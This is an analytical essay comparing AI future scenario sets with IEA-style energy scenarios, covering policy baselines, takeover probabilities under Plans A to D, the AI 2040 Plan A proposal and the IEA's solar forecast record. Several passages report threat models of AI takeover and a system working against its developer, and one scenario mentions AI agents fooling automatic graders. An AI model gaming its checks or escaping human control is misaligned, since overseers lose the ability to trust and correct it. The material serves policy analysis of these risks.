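The OECD's set doesn't hold policy fixed. It defines each path by its result and allows almost any mixture of policy and technology to have produced it. The paper lists possible causes for each path, and policy is always among them. For example, progress might stall because existing methods reach a technical limit, because investors pull out, or because "policy deliberately or unintentionally stalls development". The paper also notes that governments decide how much energy and water AI developers can get.

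The four paths are enough for an education minister who wants to know what school-leavers will compete with in 2030, since it makes little difference to her whether AI progress slowed because of a treaty or because researchers ran out of ideas. But someone drafting the treaty needs to know how much it would slow progress, which can't be estimated from the four paths.

### Speed and concentration

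The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, arranges the scenarios in its *Advanced AI possible futures* on a grid. The vertical axis is the speed of AI progress, and the horizontal axis is how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. The CFG says the positions on the grid are approximate and the two dimensions are not precisely defined.

In Plateau, one scenario in the grid, a shortage of data limits progress, and AI agents learn to fool the automatic checkers that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, while Europe builds on open-source models. By 2027, smaller and cheaper systems run on local machines and suit local languages. AI settles into useful but narrow roles. Each of the CFG's scenarios has two endings, as does AI 2027, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project.

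Governments can influence both axes, though neither is itself a policy. A competition authority can break up a dominant company or let it buy its rivals. Export controls can keep advanced chips in a few countries, and public computing centres can help small developers catch up. Readers can't tell whether the market or the law produced the concentrated development at one side of the grid. They also can't tell how much Europe's success in Plateau depends on public money.

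### Electricity for data centres

The IEA knows the policy-based method well but uses a different one for AI. Its *Energy and AI* (2025) has a Base Case for data centres' electricity demand and three sensitivity cases, which change a few inputs to see how far the result moves. *Energy demand from AI*, part of the same report, puts data centres' electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and at 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 in the Base Case.

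| Case | What changes from the Base Case | Terawatt-hours in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster; supply chains hold up; data centres are more flexible | More than 1,700 |
| Base | – | About 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | Software, hardware and buildings waste less energy | About 970 |
| Headwinds | People adopt AI more slowly; local bottlenecks delay construction | About 700 |

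The latest edition, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), barely changes the central projection. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA now projects 950 for 2030. Shortages of memory chips, grid connections and other inputs have made very fast growth in the next few years less likely, but growth after 2030 could be higher than the agency previously thought. *The IEA Weighs in*, an article by a peer reviewer of the first report, describes the near-term cut to the Lift-Off Case as the only significant revision.

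The three sensitivity cases deal with efficiency, the uptake of AI and bottlenecks in the energy sector, but the bottlenecks depend partly on law. The 2026 report describes planning and regulatory systems strained by the large number of applications to build data centres, and it discusses public policy support as one influence on demand. A government that issued permits faster would move its country away from Headwinds and towards Lift-Off. But these two cases also differ in how fast people adopt AI, so the gap of about 1,000 terawatt-hours between them doesn't measure the effect of faster permits alone.

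Holding policy fixed may be sensible for a grid operator, who has to build for demand whatever its cause, but it is less clearly so for energy ministers. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the 2026 report, estimates that extra economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. It adds that energy policy and energy technology affect demand much more.

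### Why leave policy out?

The Government Office for Science says it holds policy fixed in its scenarios because policymakers need to test new ideas against different futures. If a scenario already included a licensing law for AI developers, an official could not use it to compare outcomes with and without that law.

The test can be laid out as a grid, with a government's options down the side and the scenarios along the top. The office supplies the scenarios, and each department supplies its own options. Suppose an employment minister is considering a scheme to retrain 200,000 office workers. In Slow Burn, few of them need it. In Augmented Growth, it may help people move into the new jobs, and in Transformation Economy, it is far too small. She learns that the scheme should be easy to expand, without anyone having to predict which scenario will occur.

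This design also lets one set serve the whole government. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in the workshops for the 2026 edition, and a scenario written around one ministry's plans would be of little use to the others. There may be a political advantage too, since civil servants who publish a scenario in which the government's policy fails are likely to hear about it from ministers. (That is a guess about motives. The office says only that its reports are not statements of policy.)

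Britain's position strengthens the argument, because the leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese. The 2024 report also warns against overstating any single government's influence. A country that can do little to change the speed of AI progress may reasonably take that speed as given and concentrate on preparing for its effects.

The office used its first set of scenarios to identify measures that would help in all of them, such as reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI safely and working more closely with other countries. A department can act on these measures before it knows which scenario is closest to the truth.

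### Policies that change the scenario itself

The grid gives a fair test only if the government's choice leaves the chances of the scenarios alone. In symbols:

P(scenario | policy) = P(scenario)

A retraining scheme comes close to meeting this condition, but a rule requiring a person to approve every important decision made by AI does not, because it would directly change adoption and displacement, two of the factors that define the scenarios.

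As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are equally likely, and mass unemployment in Transformation Economy would cost the country £50 billion. The approval rule costs £5 billion in either scenario. An official who takes each scenario as given will reject the rule because it adds £5 billion to the cost of both. But if the rule raises the chance of Augmented Growth from 50% to 80%, the expected cost of unemployment falls from £25 billion to £10 billion. After subtracting the £5 billion for the rule, the country's expected saving is £10 billion.

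The office anticipates part of this problem. It advises users to ask whether their proposal makes some scenarios more likely, and it recommends "backcasting", the method behind the IEA's net-zero scenario, though each user has to build the scenario themselves. This advice is sound, but officials must still rely on their own judgement about how a proposal changes the likelihood of each scenario, which a policy-based set would help them assess. Policy-free scenarios are therefore much better suited to policies for coping with AI than to policies for steering it.

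The health department avoided some of the difficulty when it adapted the set. It held AI capability fixed at an advanced level and varied how the health and care system gains access to AI, governs it and uses it.

### What existing laws and promises achieve

Because the British scenarios leave out policy, they also lack a baseline. No two of them differ only in policy. The scenarios in each of two pairs have the same capability score but differ on all five other factors, so the effect of a law is even harder to isolate than in the IEA's exploratory scenarios.

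The "no UK intervention" assumption can't replace a current-policies scenario. It is there to test proposals, and the 2024 report calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. A minister who wants to know how much protection today's rules provide, or how much a manifesto promise would provide if kept, has no scenario to consult.

This gap affects one of the office's main findings, which warns that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention". The warning implies a comparison with a world in which the British government does intervene, but the set omits that world by design. The warning may well be right, and many of the experts the office consulted believe that governments need to act.

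### Policy under other names

In these scenarios, other governments make large policy choices, which the set lists under headings such as "distribution" and "global cooperation". In Open Frontier, export controls help to limit the supply of computing power. In Take-Off, the United States has merged its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership. It shares the best systems with close allies after several months and with the public several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry.

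The British scenarios also vary companies' policies. In Take-Off, developers stop releasing models that anyone can download, and the leading system gains control of critical infrastructure after people dismiss safety concerns. In Augmented Growth, developers have learned from dangerous incidents and usually put proper safeguards around their systems. An announced-pledges scenario would separately examine commitments such as an AI company's voluntary safety promise, but in the British set such a promise is one part of the security score.

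Even the UK's own policies appear in the scenarios. In Transformation Economy, British planning constraints, which British law governs, partly cause the compute shortages. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK and four other countries, have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. So this scenario, which has the best security, depends partly on an agreement that the British government must have joined.

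In 2023, the office deliberately left out any largely benign future because most of the experts it spoke to thought good outcomes would require policy. In 2026, it added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, and included allied standards and legal limits on automation in the scenario. Those policies may explain how a favourable scenario got into the set. The scores don't show an official who wants that outcome for Britain whether to start with diplomacy, employment law or AI safety research.

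## Which AI scenarios vary the policy?

A few research groups outside government have written AI scenarios that do vary the policy. The scenarios describe what would follow if the United States raced ahead, regulated its companies, sabotaged its rivals or agreed with China to slow down. They are closer to the energy method than the British or OECD sets are, but they define policy as a broad strategy rather than a list of measures like the IEA's.

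### The two endings of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published AI 2027 in April 2025 as its best guess at how superintelligence might arrive. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI during 2027. This sets off an intelligence explosion, a loop in which better systems speed up the research that produces still better systems, and superintelligence follows within the year.

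The story then splits in two. In the race ending, the United States and China compete so hard that people lose control of their AI. In the slowdown ending, the leading American developer holds back after finding signs that its best system is working against it, and a small group of people stays in charge. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with the project's director Daniel Kokotajlo, sums up the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

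The two endings of AI 2027 share the same history up to the split, so they are easier to compare than any two of the British scenarios. But they split over a decision by a handful of company leaders and officials about one AI system, and the law is the same in both. A legislator could learn from them that a well-timed pause might matter a great deal, but not which law would bring one about.

### Greenblatt's ladder of political will

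In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a set with more steps. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks five plans by how much political will they require. The more will there is, the more time people have to make AI safe before it becomes too powerful to control:

- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI capabilities.
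- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years.
- Plan C: the leading AI company uses its own lead over competitors, which is two to nine months.
- Plan D: few people in the company care, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.
- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75% risk under Plan E. He concludes that safety researchers should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

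A country can have a strict law without the political will to enforce it. Suppose it passes a strict licensing law for AI developers but gives the regulator no staff. A current-policies scenario would count the law because it is in force, while Greenblatt would put the country near the bottom of his ladder. His approach may well predict the outcome better, but two analysts who disagree about a government's political will can't settle the question the way they could settle whether a law is in force.

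### Plan A as a scenario

The AI Futures Project released its second large scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, on 9 July 2026, with Greenblatt among its six authors. In its launch post, *AI 2040*, the team describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the premise is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

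In Hamamoto's account, AI is the biggest issue in the American presidential election by 2028. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal and China accepts. The owners of large data centres declare what they have bought, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while people keep using existing models. By the end of that year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its compute, the specialised chips that train and run AI.

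Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever safety requires it, developers publish nearly all their research, companies in many countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders, and governments keep the means to undo the progress. In 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments halt development again. For several years, these systems work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. In 2040, regulators let development continue towards superintelligence.

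The team proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep progress reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, explains its assumptions in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). America makes wise choices because the story requires it. Every other country behaves as it plausibly would, including trying to thwart America when that serves its interests. The team therefore had to find reasons for China to sign an agreement. One is that China is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

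Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that only Plan A's main proposals are meant as recommendations, and that readers should by default take everything else as a prediction of what would follow from them. Plan A is therefore an unusual hybrid, because it has the purpose of a target scenario but runs forward from an assumed policy, as the IEA's exploratory scenarios do. The IEA's net-zero scenario reaches net zero because the modellers require it to, whereas Plan A can fail, and the team wrote a branch in which regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake.

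Lawfare calls the document a policy roadmap and an example of "scenario scrutiny", testing a proposal by writing out in detail how it would work. According to Hamamoto, the team thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test. For example, a treaty that sounds sensible in a paragraph may seem much less so once it has to specify who inspects which building and in what year.

### What else the president could do

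The team also wrote short scenarios for other choices the United States could make in 2029. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend as little as 1% of their resources on safety. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety, and a variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. In Plan B, the United States also sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time. In Plan S, governments shut down frontier development for at least a few years.

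Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, compared the plans in a supplement. Hamamoto reports these estimates from it, in which "takeover" means that AI systems with goals of their own seize control:

| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
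| B: sabotage | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: company spends its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The times and the chances of avoiding takeover are Lifland's own. The last column gives the range across five of the authors, who all consider Plan D the most likely.

Kokotajlo says that in the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States and China negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China check that it is complying. Much of the difference between these plans and Plan A therefore comes from whether the United States admits foreign inspectors to its data centres. Policymakers can act on a choice that specific, and the British scenarios don't include one like it.

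### Putting the probabilities together

The IEA refuses to say how likely its policy baselines are, while the AI Futures Project has published both halves of the sum: the chance of each policy and the chance of the outcome under it. As a rough illustration, take the midpoint of each range in the last column. The five plans then have a combined probability of 89.5%. Multiplying each midpoint by the plan's chance of avoiding takeover and adding up the results gives 35%, and 0.35 / 0.895 ≈ 0.39. If one of the five plans happens, humanity would have about a 39% chance of avoiding takeover. (None of the authors has endorsed that figure, which mixes Lifland's estimates with those of his colleagues.)

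The same numbers can be used to estimate the effect of a change in policy. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding takeover by 0.10 × (72 − 25) = 4.7 points. Moving them from Plan D to Plan C+ would raise it by 2 points. A campaigner who thinks domestic regulation is three times as easy to bring about as a treaty with China should therefore work on domestic regulation, even though Plan A is much better.

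Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures in his table, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The authors also disagree widely about what would happen under a single policy. For Plan C, lead author Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at about 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. That spread of roughly 50 percentage points is larger than the 47-point gap between Plans A and D in Lifland's table. Readers may therefore learn more about how dangerous the future is by asking which author is right about the technology than by asking which plan governments will choose.

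The 80,000 Hours summary gives different figures, with a 5 to 20% chance that Plan A "or something like it" happens and, if it does, a risk of total catastrophe that Kokotajlo puts at roughly 15%. The looser wording may explain the higher chance of adoption. The catastrophe figure is harder to reconcile with the supplement, where individual authors put the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A at 70 to 81%, which leaves a risk of 19 to 30%. Perhaps Kokotajlo doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe. The supplement's figures are better to use because it defines the plans and the outcomes separately.

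Even 19% is well above the 7% that Greenblatt gave for his own Plan A nine months earlier. Both plans are labelled A and share a general idea, but they are defined differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Halts, national projects and possible worlds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, sorts possible government responses into four scenarios. In Light-Touch, governments regulate AI about as little as they do today. In US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to damage rival projects. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them.

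MIRI considers a halt the most credible way to avoid extinction, and its researchers have since drafted a treaty to impose one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The treaty sets no end date and would last until development can proceed without the risks, so it resembles Plan S more than Plan A.

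A workshop by the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, combined four possible worlds of 2030 with forecasts about policies. Because the worlds are kept separate from the policies, forecasters can in principle estimate how much a policy would change the chance of each world. The British government leaves that estimate to each official's judgement.

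### How well do they fit the energy categories?

The table places each scenario in the nearest of the four energy categories:

| Set | Current policies | Stated policies | Announced pledges | Target | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Race ending, loosely | – | – | – | Slowdown ending |
| Greenblatt | Plans D and E, loosely | – | – | Plan A | Plans B and C |
| AI 2040 | Plan D, loosely | – | – | Plans A and S | Plans B, C and C+ |
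| MIRI | Light-Touch, loosely | – | – | Off Switch and Halt | US National Project, Threat of Sabotage |
| Metaculus and Future of Life Institute | – | – | – | – | All four worlds |

The two middle columns are empty because none of these sets has a scenario in which legislatures pass the AI bills now before them and do nothing more, or one in which AI companies keep all their published safety commitments. Without such scenarios, nobody can calculate an implementation gap or an ambition gap for AI. Plan C+ comes closest to stated policies because it includes domestic regulation, but Lifland defines it by its effect, a slowdown of at least two months, rather than by any particular bill.

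The first column is only a loose match for current policies, because a current-policies scenario needs an inventory of the laws in force on a cut-off date, and none of these sets appears to have one. Kokotajlo calls Plan D the "default" or "do nothing" plan, but in it the government would make large new decisions to work with AI companies, put AI in charge of military tasks, and build new weapons and robot factories. Plan D is a forecast of how governments will behave if nobody changes their minds, which is closer to "business as usual" than to current policies in the IEA's sense.

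The gap between Plans D and A measures the benefit of a treaty relative to a reckless race. It doesn't show how much protection existing laws already provide, or how much a government would lose by repealing them.

### Is it a forecast or a wish?

Plan A mixes recommendations with predictions, so readers have trouble telling which events the team wants and which it merely expects. When Luisa Rodriguez raised this in an 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said he felt "a bit bad" about it and pointed to a supplement that separates the two. As an example of something that is partly both, he described how AI in the story makes America so rich that the government pays every citizen a dividend and sends foreigners a much smaller one. The team recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but it based the ratio on what it thought America would realistically do. Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments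 in the long run.

The year in the title may also mislead people who read only the headline into thinking the team wants to hand power to superintelligent AI by 2040. Alexander writes that the date serves the narrative, and that if trustworthy AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should give them that long.

The scenario's economic forecasts have drawn the sharpest disbelief. Its economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, whereas American growth is usually around 3% a year. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one, which makes him wonder about the policy recommendations that rest on it. The team admits that its figures are uncertain but stands by the broader claim that AI will transform the economy. At launch, Alexander gave the dividend for 2035 as $1.6 million a person;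 by October, Hamamoto found about $1 million in the revised text. The case for a verified slowdown doesn't depend on either number, but the scenario's promise that a slowdown would still make everyone rich does depend on very fast growth.

Readers of the launch post also questioned the politics. One argued that the story requires American leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028, and that it leaves out the simplest popular response, a government takeover of the AI companies. Kokotajlo generally answers doubts about feasibility by saying that people in Washington know what is possible now but are poor judges of what will be possible after AI has changed the world. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect Plan A in particular, and he considers any major deal with China unlikely.

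### Would the plan work?

Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 role-playing games in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. Most began with the United States and China racing, and these usually ended with AI in a position to take over if its goals were bad. About ten began with the two countries interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. About two of those ten still failed, in the same way: the players limited compute without making research transparent, safety work made little progress, and a new American administration then lifted the limits. The games are weak evidence about alignment, because the person playing the AI decided whether its goals were good, but they are more informative about how a deal might fail.

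The most developed criticism concerns what happens after such a failure. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson, points out that Plan A holds back software while data centres keep growing. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of C since the deal began, then

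speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C)

In the scenario, compute is about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. With a fivefold speedup for each tenfold increase in compute, an explosion would be 25 times faster (5²) in 2033 and 625 times faster (5⁴) in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

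How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. But if that risk is only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, a broken deal could leave the world much worse off than no deal.

The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation, whereas under Plan A, if America cheats, China must destroy American data centres knowing that it will lose its own. The factories and robots that could rebuild them would have to be destroyed too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments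 could still add compute later, but they would find it very hard to scrap trillions of dollars' worth of machines.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. He still prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to go wrong than larger copies of familiar ones, and he wants spare compute so that developers can use safer methods that may be ten times less efficient. Each plan therefore builds up something that is hard to undo. Davidson's argument for keeping options open seems stronger for politicians, since they have more experience blocking construction than ordering finished buildings destroyed.

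Davidson also worries that Plan A helps China catch up. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. If both sides carried out the destruction, they would fall back on stored chips, of which the United States holds 80% and China 8%. The United States' position after a breakdown thus depends heavily on whether the threat works.

Others think the plan is too gentle. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch thread proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that if a deal failed, another race would be 10 to 20 years away. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, could win in a world without them. The commenter thought spies would probably find such a project.

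The same commenter imagined how regulators would work day to day. In this example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and American officials take months to notice that the method makes AI more deceptive. By then, other companies have copied it. The president is busy with a dispute over a war in the Middle East and a speech at an environmentalist conference. The commenter doubted that such regulation could slow software progress by more than a factor of two. Kokotajlo supports this worry by naming bad decisions by regulators as the most likely way for Plan A to fail, especially in its early years.

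The policy writer Séb Krier objects that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan does leave room for adjustment, because each country regulates its own companies and governments argue over hard cases as they arise.

Kokotajlo now wishes the story had America regulate its own AI companies first and then ask China to do the same, because China would take the offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted the burden, and America would get some protection even if the talks failed. Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 the team published tentative options for domestic rules, such as requiring companies to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to transparent safety work. These rules are specific enough that a forecaster could include them in a policy baseline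 and later check whether Congress had adopted them.

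## How well have policy-based scenarios matched events?

Energy scenarios are old enough to check against what happened. In *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland checked editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. They found that the IEA had projected total energy demand fairly well but badly underestimated solar power. Whether the solar errors count against the method depends on why they occurred.

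### What the comparison found

Lopez and colleagues separated normative scenarios from outlook scenarios, which follow from the policies of the time. They then compared the projections in successive editions with the recorded figures.

In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke (2025) found that the outlook scenarios had followed actual energy demand closely. Extending a straight line would also have done well, because demand rose almost steadily, interrupted only by the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In the normative scenarios published since 2010, demand levels off from about 2020, but actual demand kept rising.

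A projection can also be right about the total but wrong about its parts. In its 2006 to 2008 editions, the IEA projected enormous growth in coal power, like that in the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5. It had cut this projection substantially by 2010, and cut it deeply again in the 2020 to 2022 editions. Nuclear power has grown more slowly than in any of the normative scenarios since 2010.

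The solar projections were much less accurate. In the 2022 edition's net-zero scenario, yearly installations peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040. The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024, according to a summary of the study that Lopez and two colleagues wrote for pv magazine. Installations came within 10% of the projected peak 16 years early. That 2022 scenario had the most solar capacity of any in the editions they studied.

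In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey described how the exploratory scenarios went wrong on solar. He wrote that the New Policies Scenario, a forerunner of the Stated Policies Scenario, kept yearly installations at about their latest level. Each year the IEA raised the starting point to match the new data, then again projected that installations would stay flat.

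DNV's *Energy Transition Outlook* gives yearly installations of 10 gigawatts in 2010 and 100 in 2019, which shows how fast such an error builds up. In 2010, the flat-line rule would have projected 10 gigawatts a year for the next nine years, or 90 in total. If installations instead grew at a steady rate, about 29% a year, the total was roughly 400 gigawatts, and the projection would have missed more than three quarters of it.

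Lopez and colleagues favour an energy system that runs entirely on renewables, so they are not neutral. This doesn't affect the installation figures, which anyone can check, but it matters more for their claim that the IEA's figure for 2050 is too low. The IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario has 15.5 terawatts of solar capacity in that year, while their own model has 63.4. Both figures come from models, and nobody can check either against events yet.

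Other reviewers found a similar pattern. Sven Teske examined editions going back to 2000 and concluded that the IEA had overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture and underestimated renewables. The IEA left out some sources, such as offshore wind, until they were already supplying a significant amount of electricity.

DNV, a Norwegian firm that advises the energy industry, underestimated solar growth, as the IEA did. In its 2022 outlook, it expected the world to add 300 to 500 gigawatts of solar a year from 2030 onwards, but annual additions passed 500 gigawatts in 2024. DNV was forecasting and did not hold policy fixed, so freezing policy can't be the whole explanation for such misses.

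### Which assumption failed?

A projection of solar installations depends on assumptions about policy, technology and growth:

installations = f(policy, technology, growth)

Here f is the model that turns the assumptions into a number. The same miss can mean different things depending on which assumption was wrong. Suppose a forecaster projected in 2020 that, under the laws then in force, a country would install 10 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, but it installed 30.

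If parliament passed a generous subsidy in 2021, the projection may have been sound even though it didn't match events, because it assumed no new laws. The energy minister could cite the projection as evidence that her subsidy worked.

Now suppose that parliament did nothing, and panels became much cheaper than the forecaster had assumed. The projection was then wrong even though policy had not changed, and the minister should draw nearly the opposite lesson. Solar was going to grow without her help, and a subsidy would have gone largely to people who were about to buy panels anyway.

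Or perhaps the economy grew twice as fast as expected and the country needed more electricity from every source. Solar's share of the total may have matched the forecaster's projection. The minister learns little about solar policy from this, but coal and gas probably exceeded their projections too, so emissions are higher than she planned for.

In practice, all three assumptions will be somewhat wrong. The forecaster can measure how much each contributed to the error by rerunning the old model and replacing the assumptions with the real figures one at a time. Suppose the result rises from 10 to 14 gigawatts with the laws parliament passed, then to 27 with the actual cost of panels, and to 30 with actual growth. The policy error is then 4 gigawatts, the technology error 13 and the growth error 3. As with the gap between two scenarios, the split depends somewhat on the order of the steps.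 If the result is still wrong with all the real figures, f is wrong as well.

Even without such a rerun, the record suggests that errors about growth explain little of the IEA's miss on solar. If the IEA had been badly wrong about growth, its figures for total demand should have been far off too, but they were close.

Policy is harder to rule out as a cause of the low forecasts. Governments kept adding support for solar after each cut-off date, so forecasts that held policy fixed at that date would be too low each time. But installations also exceeded those in the normative scenarios, which assume governments do whatever the climate target requires, even though real governments did much less. This points to technology as the cause, although not conclusively. The scenarios meet their targets with a mix of technologies, so a government could do less than they assume overall and still do more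 for solar.

The IEA's solar cost assumptions also seem to have been too high. In 2015 the Energy Watch Group, a German-led network, said that solar costs had already reached the levels the IEA was using for 2025 to 2040, as reported in pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). Lopez and colleagues suspect a problem with the model's structure too. It seems to include only large, utility-owned batteries, leaving out home batteries and electric cars that feed power back to the grid. With less storage, a model can use less of the solar power generated at midday.

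The normative scenarios assume strong climate policy, which governments mostly did not adopt. Slow growth in nuclear power therefore doesn't show that the modellers misjudged the technology, though they may have. Pielke suggests that the IEA might have been too early rather than wrong about nuclear power.

Policy can also change abruptly. Resources for the Future attributes much of the recent disruption in energy expectations to US policy changes in 2025, after the IEA had finished its 2024 edition. Evans reports that in the next edition, near-term coal use under stated policies was about 6% higher and oil use fell more slowly after its peak. The revised totals alone don't show how much of the change came from US policy and how much from new demand data.

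### Can anyone score a conditional scenario?

Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* reports that the IEA responds to its critics by saying it doesn't make forecasts. If the agency describes what would follow from a set of policies and governments then adopt different ones, the scenario can't, strictly speaking, be judged right or wrong.

De Vos and de Jager (2014), in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables*, accept that the *Outlook* sketches possible pathways. But they point out that it appears every year, so readers can see how well it does, and that policymakers treat it as the most authoritative exercise of its kind.

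Pielke also agrees that scenarios aren't forecasts. He traces the term to the RAND Corporation in the 1960s, where Herman Kahn chose it partly because it sounded unglamorous and didn't imply that anyone should take a given scenario seriously. But Pielke argues that scenarios made to inform policy must meet a higher standard. They must be somewhat plausible to be useful in practice, and their makers must evaluate them and correct course.

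The solar record makes Pielke's plausibility standard awkward to apply. In 2010, most energy modellers would have found a scenario with nearly 600 gigawatts of solar installations in 2024 absurd, yet the coal boom projected in the 2006 to 2008 editions had seemed plausible enough to publish. A plausibility test would have removed the more accurate scenario and kept the less accurate one. Pielke acknowledges this problem and suggests that for fast-moving technologies, "what if?" scenarios may be more useful than ones limited to what seems plausible today.

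A single miss proves little about a conditional projection, but the projection can be tested when its condition comes roughly true. The stated-policies scenario should come closest to meeting its condition, because IEA analysts include only the plans they think governments will carry out. If the condition fails, the analysts can still rerun the model with the policies governments adopted.

The direction of the errors also matters. If each edition were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, ten misses in a row on the same side would have a probability of about 1 in 500. The real probability is much higher because successive editions share a model and many assumptions. Still, an agency that sees the same kind of miss year after year has good reason to look for a fault in its method, whether it calls the results scenarios or forecasts.

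The IEA also makes unconditional claims about where the world is heading, which anyone could score without rerunning a model. In the foreword to the 2025 edition, Birol wrote that the world is "currently heading towards outcomes in the range of 2.5-3 °C" of warming (IEA (2025)).

### The British AI scenarios after three years

AI scenario sets have a much shorter record, but it already contains a miss of the same kind. The Government Office for Science drew up its first set in 2023. Its lowest plausible capability level for the best AI systems of 2030 was "call and response" systems that improve gradually and work under human oversight. Its highest was a first form of artificial general intelligence that could improve itself and set its own goals.

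By June 2026, developers had exceeded the lower bound. The Government Office for Science describes in its new edition a change from passive chatbots to agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. It cites METR's estimate that, with around 50% success, the best systems could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months.

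The office responded by moving the starting point, as the IEA did with solar. In the new set, even the weakest AI of 2030 automates many digital tasks, so scores from the two editions aren't directly comparable. The office cut the capability score of the scenario now called Open Frontier from 3 to 1, yet its AI now writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at cybersecurity.

In 2023 the office listed a few developments that it considered fairly certain, including two that still held in 2026: frontier models would keep improving, and a small group of companies would stay at or near the frontier. The office was less prepared for the Chinese companies. The 2023 report names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leaders, while the new one says that the Chinese firm DeepSeek helped end America's uncontested lead in January 2025. Models that anyone can download now match the best proprietary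 ones after about three months.

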